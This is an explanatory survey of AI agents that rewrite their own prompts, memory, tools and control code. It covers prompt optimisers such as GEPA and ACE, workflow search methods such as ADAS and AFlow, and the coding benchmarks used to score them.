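# AI agents that rewrite their own code, prompts and scaffolding

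## What a self-rewriting agent consists of

A self-rewriting agent is a program that is built around a large language model and changes parts of its own software to do its work better. It can change the instructions the model receives, the tools the model can call, the notes it keeps between tasks, and the code that determines when to call the model and what to do with the answer. The model itself stays as its developer trained it. Coding agents are the natural test case because an agent that can edit a software repository can also edit the repository that holds its own code.

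The idea is much older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design better machines, and in the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code, which it could alter and try out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats an old criticism that EURISKO worked largely because its user read the outputs and pruned the bad rules by hand. Language models have made it much easier to come up with sensible changes to a program, but somebody or something still has to judge whether a change helped.

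### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and it retains nothing of the exchange afterward. A person using one to fix a bug could paste in the code, try the suggestion, paste in the error message and ask again. In an agent, software carries out these steps. A program called the control loop sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions and the task, then checks the reply for a tool call, such as opening a file or running the tests. It runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished or the time or money runs out. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes or records that the loop loads into the prompt on later tasks.

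Everything here except the model is the scaffold, which many papers call the harness. A scaffold can be very small. Mini-swe-agent, which the testing company Vals AI uses for its comparisons, gives the model a short prompt and a single tool, the command line, and the model finds and edits files with standard commands. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have much more built in. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which covers bug fixing in real software, GPT 5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 76.4% in Codex. This is decent evidence that a score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, but poor evidence that simple scaffolds are better, because the mini-swe-agent run also cost about twice as much per task.

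There is a compact notation for this. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, which for a model that never changes comes to

Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ)

where θ stands for the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), Σ for the scaffold, and t counts the generations. They split the scaffold into four parts:

Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here p is the prompts, m the memory with its rules for storing and retrieving, T the tools with the interfaces for calling them, and g whatever control logic remains, such as scheduling or safety limits. Retraining a model changes θ. With frozen weights only the scaffold moves from one generation to the next:

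Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ; E)

E is the evidence from running the current agent, such as test results, error logs or proposed edits, and U is the procedure that turns this evidence into a lasting change. U has access to every scaffold so far, not just the latest, because a system may build on an older version. In a coding agent, Σ is a source-code repository, so each new generation is a set of code edits that a person can read and undo. Retraining a model is usually slower and harder to reverse.

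### The basic loop

Suppose a coding agent, version 0, has tools to read a file, run a command, and replace a file's entire contents. To change one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to output all 2,000 lines again. Sometimes it hits its output limit halfway, and sometimes it silently drops a function. Version 0 fixes 9 of 20 practice bugs.

The improver, the part of the system that makes changes, starts a round of improvement by reading the agent's code and the logs of the 11 failures. It finds that in 5 of them the agent damaged a file while rewriting it, so it proposes a new tool that takes a file name, a first line, a last line and the replacement text. It adds the tool to a copy of the repository, version 1, and runs the copy to check that the program still starts and the model can call the tool. The evaluator, here a script with the 20 bugs and their tests, then runs version 1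 on all 20. Version 1 fixes 13 bugs, compared with 9 for the original, so the system keeps the change and starts the next round from version 1.

In that round the improver finds a new kind of failure in the logs, where one edit shifts the line numbers and the next edit lands in the wrong place. The improver changes the tool so that the model specifies the text to replace instead of its position. The count rises to 15, and the system keeps this change too. In the next round, the improver adds an instruction to run the full test suite before every edit. The agent now runs out of time on several bugs, the count falls to 12, and the system discards the change. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The model could always write the correct line, but the old tool interfered with applying it.

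The task agent is the part that solves the bugs, and the development score is the count used to decide what to keep. A gain of four bugs in twenty could partly be luck, and a system scored on the same twenty bugs every round may overfit to them.

Scoring is also the expensive step. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual pattern "evaluate-and-select" and notes that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs. Testing 80 candidates on 500 tasks would take 40,000 runs. Vals AI lists a cost per task on SWE-bench Verified of $1.29 for Claude Opus 5 and $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, 40,000 runs would cost about $52,000 with Claude Opus 5 and about $4,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

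A self-rewriting agent can improve without scoring its candidates on a benchmark in every round. In the system that Ren, Rong and colleagues built, the improver writes several variants of the same parent, reads their code, and combines the changes that seem compatible. The result replaces the parent only if it passes mechanical checks that the code compiles and that the agent starts and can call its tools. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming jobs, the agent went from 60.0% to 85.6%, while two systems that did score their candidates reached 86.7% and 88.3%. Performance collapsed without the mechanical checks, so some filter seems necessary.

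### Who changes what, and for how long

People use "self-improving" for at least three different arrangements. A good first way to distinguish them is by when changes happen, which is one of the main headings in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025).

Suppose version 0 detects that it has cut a file short, restores the file, and writes it again in two pieces. This correction exists only in the agent's working state (the conversation so far and any plans in it), which the control loop discards when the task ends. The agent can make the same mistake on the next task. In the notation above, Σ has not changed, so this is not self-modification in the sense used here.

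A lasting change can also come from outside the agent. For example, a separate program reads the logs of version 0 and adds the line editor to it. Version 1 is a better agent, but the separate program is no better at improving agents than it was before. Ren, Rong and colleagues place ADAS and AFlow in this category. Both systems search for better agent designs and workflows.

When an agent edits itself, the task agent and the improver are the same program, or at least share code. Early systems of this kind include STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA. For example, version 0 uses its clumsy file-replacing tool to add a line editor to its own repository, and version 1 can then use the line editor for the next change. The arrangement attracts so much interest because a better tool for fixing other people's bugs may also be a better tool for self-modification. It may not qualify as recursive self-improvement,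 in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it.

The boundaries of self-modification are not perfectly sharp. An agent that saves a note about which command runs a project's tests, and loads it the next week, has made a lasting change to its memory, and so to its scaffold, without editing any code. By the definition above, this is a modest form of self-modification. Even an agent that edits itself rarely controls everything. In the invented example, the agent cannot rewrite the script that runs the 20 bugs and compares the counts, which is outside the repository.

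### Proving a change and testing it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, had a far stricter rule for keeping a change. As Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe it, the machine searches for rewrites of its own code and adopts one only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The proof must account for every later self-modification, since a rewrite that helps now might open the way to a harmful one later. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Applying this rule to the line editor would require a formal description of how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool, and another of the bugs that users will report next year. Nobody has either, and a better theorem prover would not help, because the theorem can't be stated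 without them. Current systems therefore run the new version and count the tasks it solves. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after Schmidhuber's design, relies on benchmark scores, which are evidence about the tasks in the benchmark and perhaps similar ones, but don't guarantee how the agent will perform on others.

### The benchmarks and how much room they have left

SWE-bench Verified measures whether an agent can fix real bugs. It consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check that each fix works and breaks nothing else. The benchmark is now nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

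That 97% also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI released the Verified set in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82, which they judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. For example, one test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some of the tasks. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed some function names from the way a project names its functions, but memory of the published fixes seems more likely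 to explain many of these passes.

An agent that starts at 97% on this benchmark can gain at most three points, so the large gains that scaffold researchers reported on it in earlier years were for weaker models. Room for improvement is also shrinking on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

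Polyglot measures whether a model can solve hard programming exercises in six languages and edit the files correctly. The Aider project (2024), which develops an open-source coding assistant, built it from the 225 hardest of 697 exercises on the teaching site Exercism, after top scores on its older Python-only test passed 80%. The model gets two attempts. It sees the test results after failing the first, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, so the score includes some correction within a task. GPT-5 reached 88% in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which leaves about 27 exercises unsolved.

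Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can complete long jobs at a computer's command line, in fields from software to science and security. Its makers keep replacing the tasks, so a score means little without the version number. When *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks, the best agents scored below 65%. On the repaired version 2.1, the top score is 87.6% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) and 91.4% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Version 3.0 brought harder tasks, and the Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Fable 5, which scored 83.8% on version 2.1, scored 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks with an eight-hour limit for each, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2%. Terminal-Bench is the only one of the three benchmarks where a better scaffold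 could still raise a leading model's score by much. Under the Terminal-Bench team's numbering rule, a change in the first digit requires everyone to rerun their agents, so a 2025 agent's score on an older version is not direct evidence of how it would do on version 4.0.

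## Improving the prompts automatically

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to change. Someone tuning a prompt by hand reads a few failed attempts, adds a sentence, and checks whether the agent does better. A prompt optimiser automates this. It needs a starting prompt, some example tasks, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a language model (the improver) that writes new prompts. The improver can be the same model that does the tasks.

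Training a neural network relies on gradients, which give the small change to each weight that would most improve the score. Prompts have no gradients in this sense, since words don't change by small amounts, and many leading models are available only through a paid service that keeps the weights private. The optimiser has to search instead. For frozen weights, the problem that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out comes to

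p* = argmaxₚ E[μ(p, x)], with at most B runs

Here x is a task of the kind the agent will face, μ(p, x) is the score from 0 to 1 that the agent gets on it with prompt p, and E is the average over such tasks. A run, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt at one task. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the optimiser estimates it from a sample, and every estimate uses up runs. If an agent solves about half its tasks, its average score on 10 of them has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a prompt that looks 10 points better may be no better.

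The simplest search is to propose and select. The improver reads a few solved examples and writes an instruction that could have produced those answers, then repeats this with other examples. The optimiser scores each instruction on validation tasks and keeps the best one. Automatic Prompt Engineer worked this way in 2022, and its improver never read a failed attempt.

### Early methods

OPRO, from 2023, gives the improver a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. If "Answer the question" scored 61 and "Work step by step, then answer" scored 68, the improver might try a more detailed version of the second. But *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score doesn't show what a prompt gets wrong.

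Promptbreeder, also from 2023, keeps a population of prompts and has a model vary them. The model follows instructions such as "make this more specific", and Promptbreeder varies these instructions too. It keeps the instructions that tend to produce good prompts, along with the prompts themselves. This was an early attempt to improve the method of improvement as well as the agent, although the only part of the method that could change was the wording of its instructions.

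DSPy is a framework for programs that call a model at several steps, and its optimisers tune the prompts for all the steps together. One of them, MIPROv2, writes candidate instructions for each step, collects sets of worked examples from successful runs, and then searches for a good combination. Agrawal and colleagues used 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per step, which gives 324 combinations for one step and about 105,000 for a two-step program. MIPROv2 tests a small share of them and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to test next.

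TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism. After a wrong answer, one model call generates suggestions for changing the answer to get a better evaluation. A second call uses these to suggest how to change the prompt so that it produces the better answer, and a third rewrites the prompt. The sequence imitates the chain rule, which training programs use to trace an error back to the weights that caused it.

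These methods imitate gradient descent only loosely. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. In some trials they gave the improver wrong answers labelled as correct. Following a wrong gradient should make a model worse, but the wrong answers caused no statistically significant drop on any of the three tasks. Asking for a new prompt in a single step also worked about as well as the chain of questions, except on the logic puzzles in one setup. They think this is because the new prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason before answering or to stay within the length limit, which an improver can give without the right answers. The evidence is decent for optimisers that accept every rewrite,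 which had 30 trials per setup, but weak for those that test each rewrite first, which had only 5.

### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also works from written criticism, but it tests each rewrite and keeps an archive of the good ones. The archive starts with only the original agent. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, which the improver may learn from, and a validation set used only for scoring.

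In each round, GEPA picks a parent from the archive and runs it on three tasks from the feedback set. The evaluator returns a score for each run and, where possible, text such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer missed. If the agent uses different prompts for different steps, GEPA rewrites one per round, in turn. The improver receives the current prompt for that step, the transcripts, the scores and the evaluator's comments. It diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt, adding any facts about the task that the agent will need again. GEPA then reruns the same three tasks. If the score rises, it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the archive; otherwise it discards the rewrite. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation set.

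One of the test agents answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches once, summarises what it found, and writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step told the model little more than to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version is about a page long and tells the model to search for what the first search missed rather than rephrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person might write the same advice after reading a few failures, but it would be hard to work out from scores alone.

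GEPA chooses parents by a rule that keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task. Suppose the archive holds three prompts with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Prompt B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Prompt C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

A greedy optimiser would always build on A. GEPA finds the best prompt for each task, which is A for tasks 1 and 2 and C for task 3. B isn't the best on any task, so it can't be a parent, even though its average is well above C's. GEPA then picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt is best, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. If B scored 0.8 on task 1, it would tie with A there, but GEPA would still drop it because A does at least as well on every task and better on task 2. GEPA keeps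 C because something in it works on task 3, and a rewrite may keep that while fixing the rest.

GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to build on seems to matter. Agrawal and colleagues ran the same optimiser with different rules, using the small open model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 6.1 points when the optimiser always built on the best prompt, 5.1 when it kept the top four, and 12.4 with GEPA's rule. In the search trees they show for the best-prompt rule, the optimiser found one improvement early and failed to improve on it for the rest of the run.

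### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and adjusts its weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each benchmark. HotpotQA consists of the Wikipedia questions described above, and HoVer requires the agent to find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. PUPA tests whether the agent can get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. The last two benchmarks test mathematics. The scores are percentages on held-out tasks with Qwen3 8B.

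| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and scored about 6 points higher on average, but GRPO won clearly on AIME-2025. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 runs, about a sixth of GRPO's.

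However, GEPA got more detailed feedback than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback identified the documents the agent still had to find, while GRPO received only a numerical score. GEPA's lead was also largest on these two benchmarks, so part of it probably comes from the richer feedback. Such feedback is worth using when it is available, but the result doesn't show that rewriting prompts generally works better than changing weights.

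Against other prompt optimisers with similar budgets, GEPA gained 12.2 points on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2.

### ACE and the collapse of long prompts

An optimiser that rewrites a whole prompt at every step can lose what it has learned. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They tested an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email and file storage. The agent kept notes on how to use the apps, and a model rewrote them after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. The paper calls this context collapse.

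The ACE method prevents this by never asking a model to rewrite the whole prompt. The prompt is a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. For example, an entry might be an instruction to keep requesting pages until one comes back empty, because an app returns long lists one page at a time. ACE divides the work among three model roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook without rewording the other entries, and removes near-duplicates.

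ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. Most of ACE's gain comes from its incremental updates. On the easier half of the test, full ACE gained 17.0 points, and a version without these updates gained 3.6. These are the developers' own results, but the difference is large and consistent with the explanation.

ACE also used about a fifth as many input tokens as GEPA during optimisation, since it doesn't keep scoring candidates on a validation set. However, its long playbook more than doubled the input for each new task. Providers charge less for text they have processed before, which offsets much of the added cost.

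A growing playbook can also fail because a rule that helps with one kind of task may hurt with another. To avoid this, the later system *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks and promotes a rule to a shared playbook only when evidence from several families supports it.

### Tests against plain baselines

Most comparisons so far have been between elaborate optimisers. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested GEPA against plain propose-and-select on the same six benchmarks. With GPT-4.1 mini the two tied, averaging 61.1%, and the plain method used 55% fewer runs. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA led by 0.4 points on average. Results varied by task. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math with GPT-4.1 mini, while the plain method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer.

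The tie depends on a longer search on HoVer. The plain method scored only 45.7% there with 620 runs, so Chen instead reported the 54.7% it reached with 7,068. With the shorter search, its average across benchmarks would have been 59.6%, using about 690 runs per benchmark against GEPA's 3,936. That would still be a good result for so few runs, given that the method doesn't use information about failures. Each figure comes from a single run of the optimiser, so small differences mean little.

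Chen also found that longer prompts can do worse. On PUPA, GEPA's prompts had 6,074 characters and scored 90.1%, while the plain method's had 1,459 and scored 94.1%. Chen attributes this to exceptions that GEPA picked up from particular training cases and that did not carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, criticise GEPA for favouring short prompts that leave out useful detail. A long playbook probably suits an agent that has to learn the quirks of many apps, but Zhang and colleagues also say that HotpotQA often benefits more from concise instructions.

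GEPA does badly when runs are scarce. Liu and colleagues gave six optimisers 250 runs each, on seven benchmarks with five models. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of cases, because its first pass over the validation set can take several hundred runs. Its average score was 59.9%, barely above the starting prompt's 59.0%. The much older OPRO reached 61.5%, and BudgetAPO, which Liu and colleagues designed for small budgets, reached 63.5%. A smaller validation set might have improved GEPA's score, so the result is evidence of a poor match between method and budget more than evidence about the value of diagnosing failures.

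A different baseline is to give the transcripts to a coding agent. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a file of stored runs and asked it to write better instructions in one pass, without testing candidates. The task model was GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode off, and the tasks were household chores in a text simulation, customer service for a shop and a phone company, and spreadsheet work. The new prompts raised scores by 16.6 points on average. GEPA, limited to 120 scored runs, raised them by 10.9 points using the same pool of tasks, though it did better on spreadsheets. The coding agent cost about $1.60 per prompt, not counting the stored runs.

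Reading all the stored runs can help, as it did in the phone-company tasks. Some customers had lost service because of an unpaid bill, but the agent never took a payment in any of the 50 stored runs. The coding agent found this gap by writing scripts to count tool calls across all the runs, then added a rule about billing. An improver that reads a few transcripts at a time is unlikely to notice that an action is missing from every run.

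Singh and colleagues also tested the original prompt with the model's reasoning mode switched on. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this did about as well as the coding agent's prompts but produced roughly three to four and a half times as much output. The comparison is rough because the reasoning scores come from an earlier round of tests, but it suggests that a good prompt partly supplies what a model could work out for itself, and that prompt optimisation may help stronger models less. The task models in all three of these 2026 comparisons were small or had reasoning switched off.

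### Choices for the user

The number of examples depends on how noisy the scores are. GEPA had 150 feedback tasks and 300 validation tasks for HotpotQA, but only 45 of each for AIME. BudgetAPO first makes 16 runs with the starting prompt to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the score from one task to the next. It then tests each prompt on

s = (σ / 0.10)²

tasks, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, which aims for a standard error of 10 points. On a benchmark of graduate-level questions σ was 0.48, so s came to 23. Larger samples leave fewer rounds. With 250 runs and two new prompts per round, there is time for 11 rounds at 10 tasks each but only 4 at 25.

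How the user picks the examples can matter more than how many there are. In one of Chen's tests on AIME, prompts chosen using the first 15 validation problems scored 46.0% on the held-out test, compared with 55.3% using a random 15 and 53.3% using all 45.

Concrete failures seem to work best as feedback. BudgetAPO shows the improver up to three failed attempts, with the requirements each one missed. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with a count of failures by type, scores fell by 8.8 points. The coding agent in Singh and colleagues' test did rely on counts, but used them to decide which transcripts to read.

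Correct answers matter when the prompt has to contain knowledge about the task. ACE did nearly as well on AppWorld without correct answers, because the Reflector can detect that something went wrong when code fails. On FiNER, where the model sorts items in financial filings into 139 types, the attempt contains no sign of a mistake. Without correct answers, ACE scored 67.3% on FiNER when learning as it went along, compared with 70.7% for the model alone. This is consistent with the finding of Melcer and colleagues that wrong answers do little harm, since their prompts gained mostly from general advice.

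The model that writes the revisions is often stronger than the one doing the tasks, which *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) describes as typical for textual gradients, but it may not need to be. Zhang and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.1 as the task model on FiNER and changed only the Reflector. The score was 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B as Reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. It fell to 66.7% when the Reflector was told to give harmful advice at every step, but only to 76.1% when the harmful advice came at every fifth step. A user with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on feedback than on the strongest available model for writing revisions.

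The optimiser should stop when more search no longer improves results on held-out tasks. Chen extended the plain method's search on HotpotQA from 1,020 runs to 6,120, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 59.0% to 63.7% but did not improve Qwen3 8B's. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the runs raised the validation score but lowered the held-out score, a sign of overfitting. The prompt with the best validation score may not be the right one to keep. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent used its record of what had generalised to choose an unvalidated prompt, which scored 52.0% on 150 test questions, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is only four questions, so the result justifies little more than testing several finalists.

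Sometimes the search for a better prompt stalls because the problem lies outside the prompt. *FAPO* (2026) tries new wording first and then changes the program's steps, and its results suggest that changing the steps can bring improvements that rewording can't.

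## Searching for better workflows and agent programs

Some improvements to an agent require changing its code rather than its prompt. For example, an agent that answers maths questions may do better if it calls the model five times and takes the most common answer, but rewording the prompt can't make the control loop do this. Researchers have built optimisers that write such code changes automatically. These optimisers usually modify a separate agent and stay fixed themselves.

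A prompt optimiser changes only the prompts p in the scaffold Σ = (p, m, T, g). If the whole agent is a program, one edit can change the prompts, memory, tools and control logic together. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), point out that languages such as Python can express any computation, so a search over code could in principle find any agent design. Language models are also good at writing code, so they propose better designs in it than they would in a notation invented for the purpose.

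Testing new programs costs more than testing new prompts. A new prompt nearly always runs and usually costs about as much per task as the old one, while a new program may crash, loop forever or call the model dozens of times per question. It is also hard to predict a program's score by reading its code.

### ADAS

The search algorithm in ADAS is Meta Agent Search. It gives the improver, which Hu and colleagues call the meta agent, a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for calling a model. The improver only has to write one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. The archive starts with several known designs, such as chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason before answering, and Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and revise its own answer.

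In each round, the improver reads the archive, describes a new design in words and writes the code for it. It then reviews its draft twice to check that the design is new and the code is correct. The system runs the new agent on validation questions, and if the code fails, the improver gets up to five attempts to fix it. The system then adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is poor. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate".

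Keeping weak designs can help the search later. Hu and colleagues tested the search on small puzzles from ARC, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 each introduced a new kind of feedback without an immediate jump in the score, and the best agent combined all three. It writes five candidate programs, gets comments on them from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revises each program up to three times, and uses the best three to produce a final answer. With GPT-3.5 it solved 13.7% of the held-out puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

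This agent can make about 40 model calls per puzzle, while the best hand-designed one samples five answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. The published code also appears to contain a mistake. To remove repetition from the comments, it splits them into words and keeps one copy of each word in no particular order, so the model receives jumbled words instead of usable advice. A search that selects agents only by score can leave a fault like this in place.

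Hu and colleagues also ran a separate 30-round search on each of four question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the agents, which used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. They then tested the agents on held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompts from OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
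| Maths (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and maths are large, but those in general knowledge and science are close to the margin of error, about 3 points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of these questions, and no arrangement of calls can supply it.

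The last column comes from searches that started without any known designs. In maths, the score was 14 points higher this way, perhaps because the known designs had narrowed the search. The gain could also be luck, since the margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between searches.

A search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on the other benchmarks. Most of this paid for running the new agents on validation questions.

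### AFlow

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the search more efficient by narrowing it and keeping a better record of what each change did. A workflow in AFlow is a set of model calls connected by code. AFlow fixes the model and its settings, and searches over the prompts and the connecting code. It also supplies ready-made pieces of workflow called operators. For example, Ensemble combines several answers into one, Review and Revise has the model check its work, and Test tries out a program. A general operator called Custom makes a model call with any prompt.

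AFlow searches a tree in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is a change to a workflow. The tree starts from a template with a single model call and no prompt. AFlow runs this template five times on the validation data and keeps only the questions on which the template's score varies a lot. This saves runs but drops questions that the template always fails and a better workflow might solve.

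Each round begins by choosing a parent from the best workflows so far and the original template. If there are n of these and workflow i has score sᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where s_max is the highest score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every workflow an equal share of 20% of the probability, and the second divides the rest in favour of high scores. With scores of 90, 88 and 80 points, the probabilities would be about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest workflow still gets an occasional turn, so the search can leave a dead end.

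The improver then receives the parent, every change already tried on it, with the results, and logs of the parent's answers beside the correct ones. It makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. AFlow then adds the change and its effect to the parent's record, so that the improver can avoid repeating a failure when it returns to that parent. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop rising.

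On grade-school maths problems, the search added operators in rounds 2 and 3, and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 it added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the improver and GPT-4o mini doing the tasks, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 on held-out questions from six benchmarks in reading, coding and maths. A single model call averaged 72.8 and the best hand-designed method averaged 76.0. The largest gain was on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where AFlow scored 83.4 and the best hand-designed method scored 73.6. Part of this gain probably comes from being able to run code, because AFlow's MBPP workflow writes and runs tests, while the hand-designed methods rely on prompting, voting and debate.

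ADAS averaged only 67.2 in the same comparison, worse than a single call. This is weak evidence against ADAS, because its archive normally starts with chain-of-thought, which averaged 74.7 here, so a careful final choice should have produced something at least that good. AFlow seems cheaper, though. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) used AFlow as a baseline and put the cost of a 20-round search at about $44.

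### Searching over whole scaffolds

ADAS and AFlow were designed mainly for questions with short answers. An agent that works at a command line for an hour can fail in many more ways, and it is hard to tell from the score which one occurred. Newer systems therefore give the improver much more of the record of each run. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites at least seven such systems from August to October 2026 alone.

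In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the improver is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. It works in a folder that holds the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate, which it searches with ordinary command-line tools. In one run it read a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between code and logs. It may rewrite the whole scaffold, a single Python file that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. Meta-Harness has no rule for which earlier candidate to build on, and it adds every new candidate that runs correctly to the folder, whatever its score. The final choice comes from the candidates with the best trade-offs between accuracy and prompt length.

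The full logs seem to help the improver most. In a text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best candidate's development score was 41.3% when the improver had only code and scores, 38.7% when it also had written summaries of the logs, and 56.7% when it could read the logs themselves.

On held-out classification questions, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, while adding less than a quarter as much text. Most of the lead came from predicting which of 215 possible criminal charges matched a case description. The scaffold lists all the possible labels and shows the most relevant past example of each. It then adds pairs of similar examples with different labels, such as two nearly identical thefts that led to different charges.

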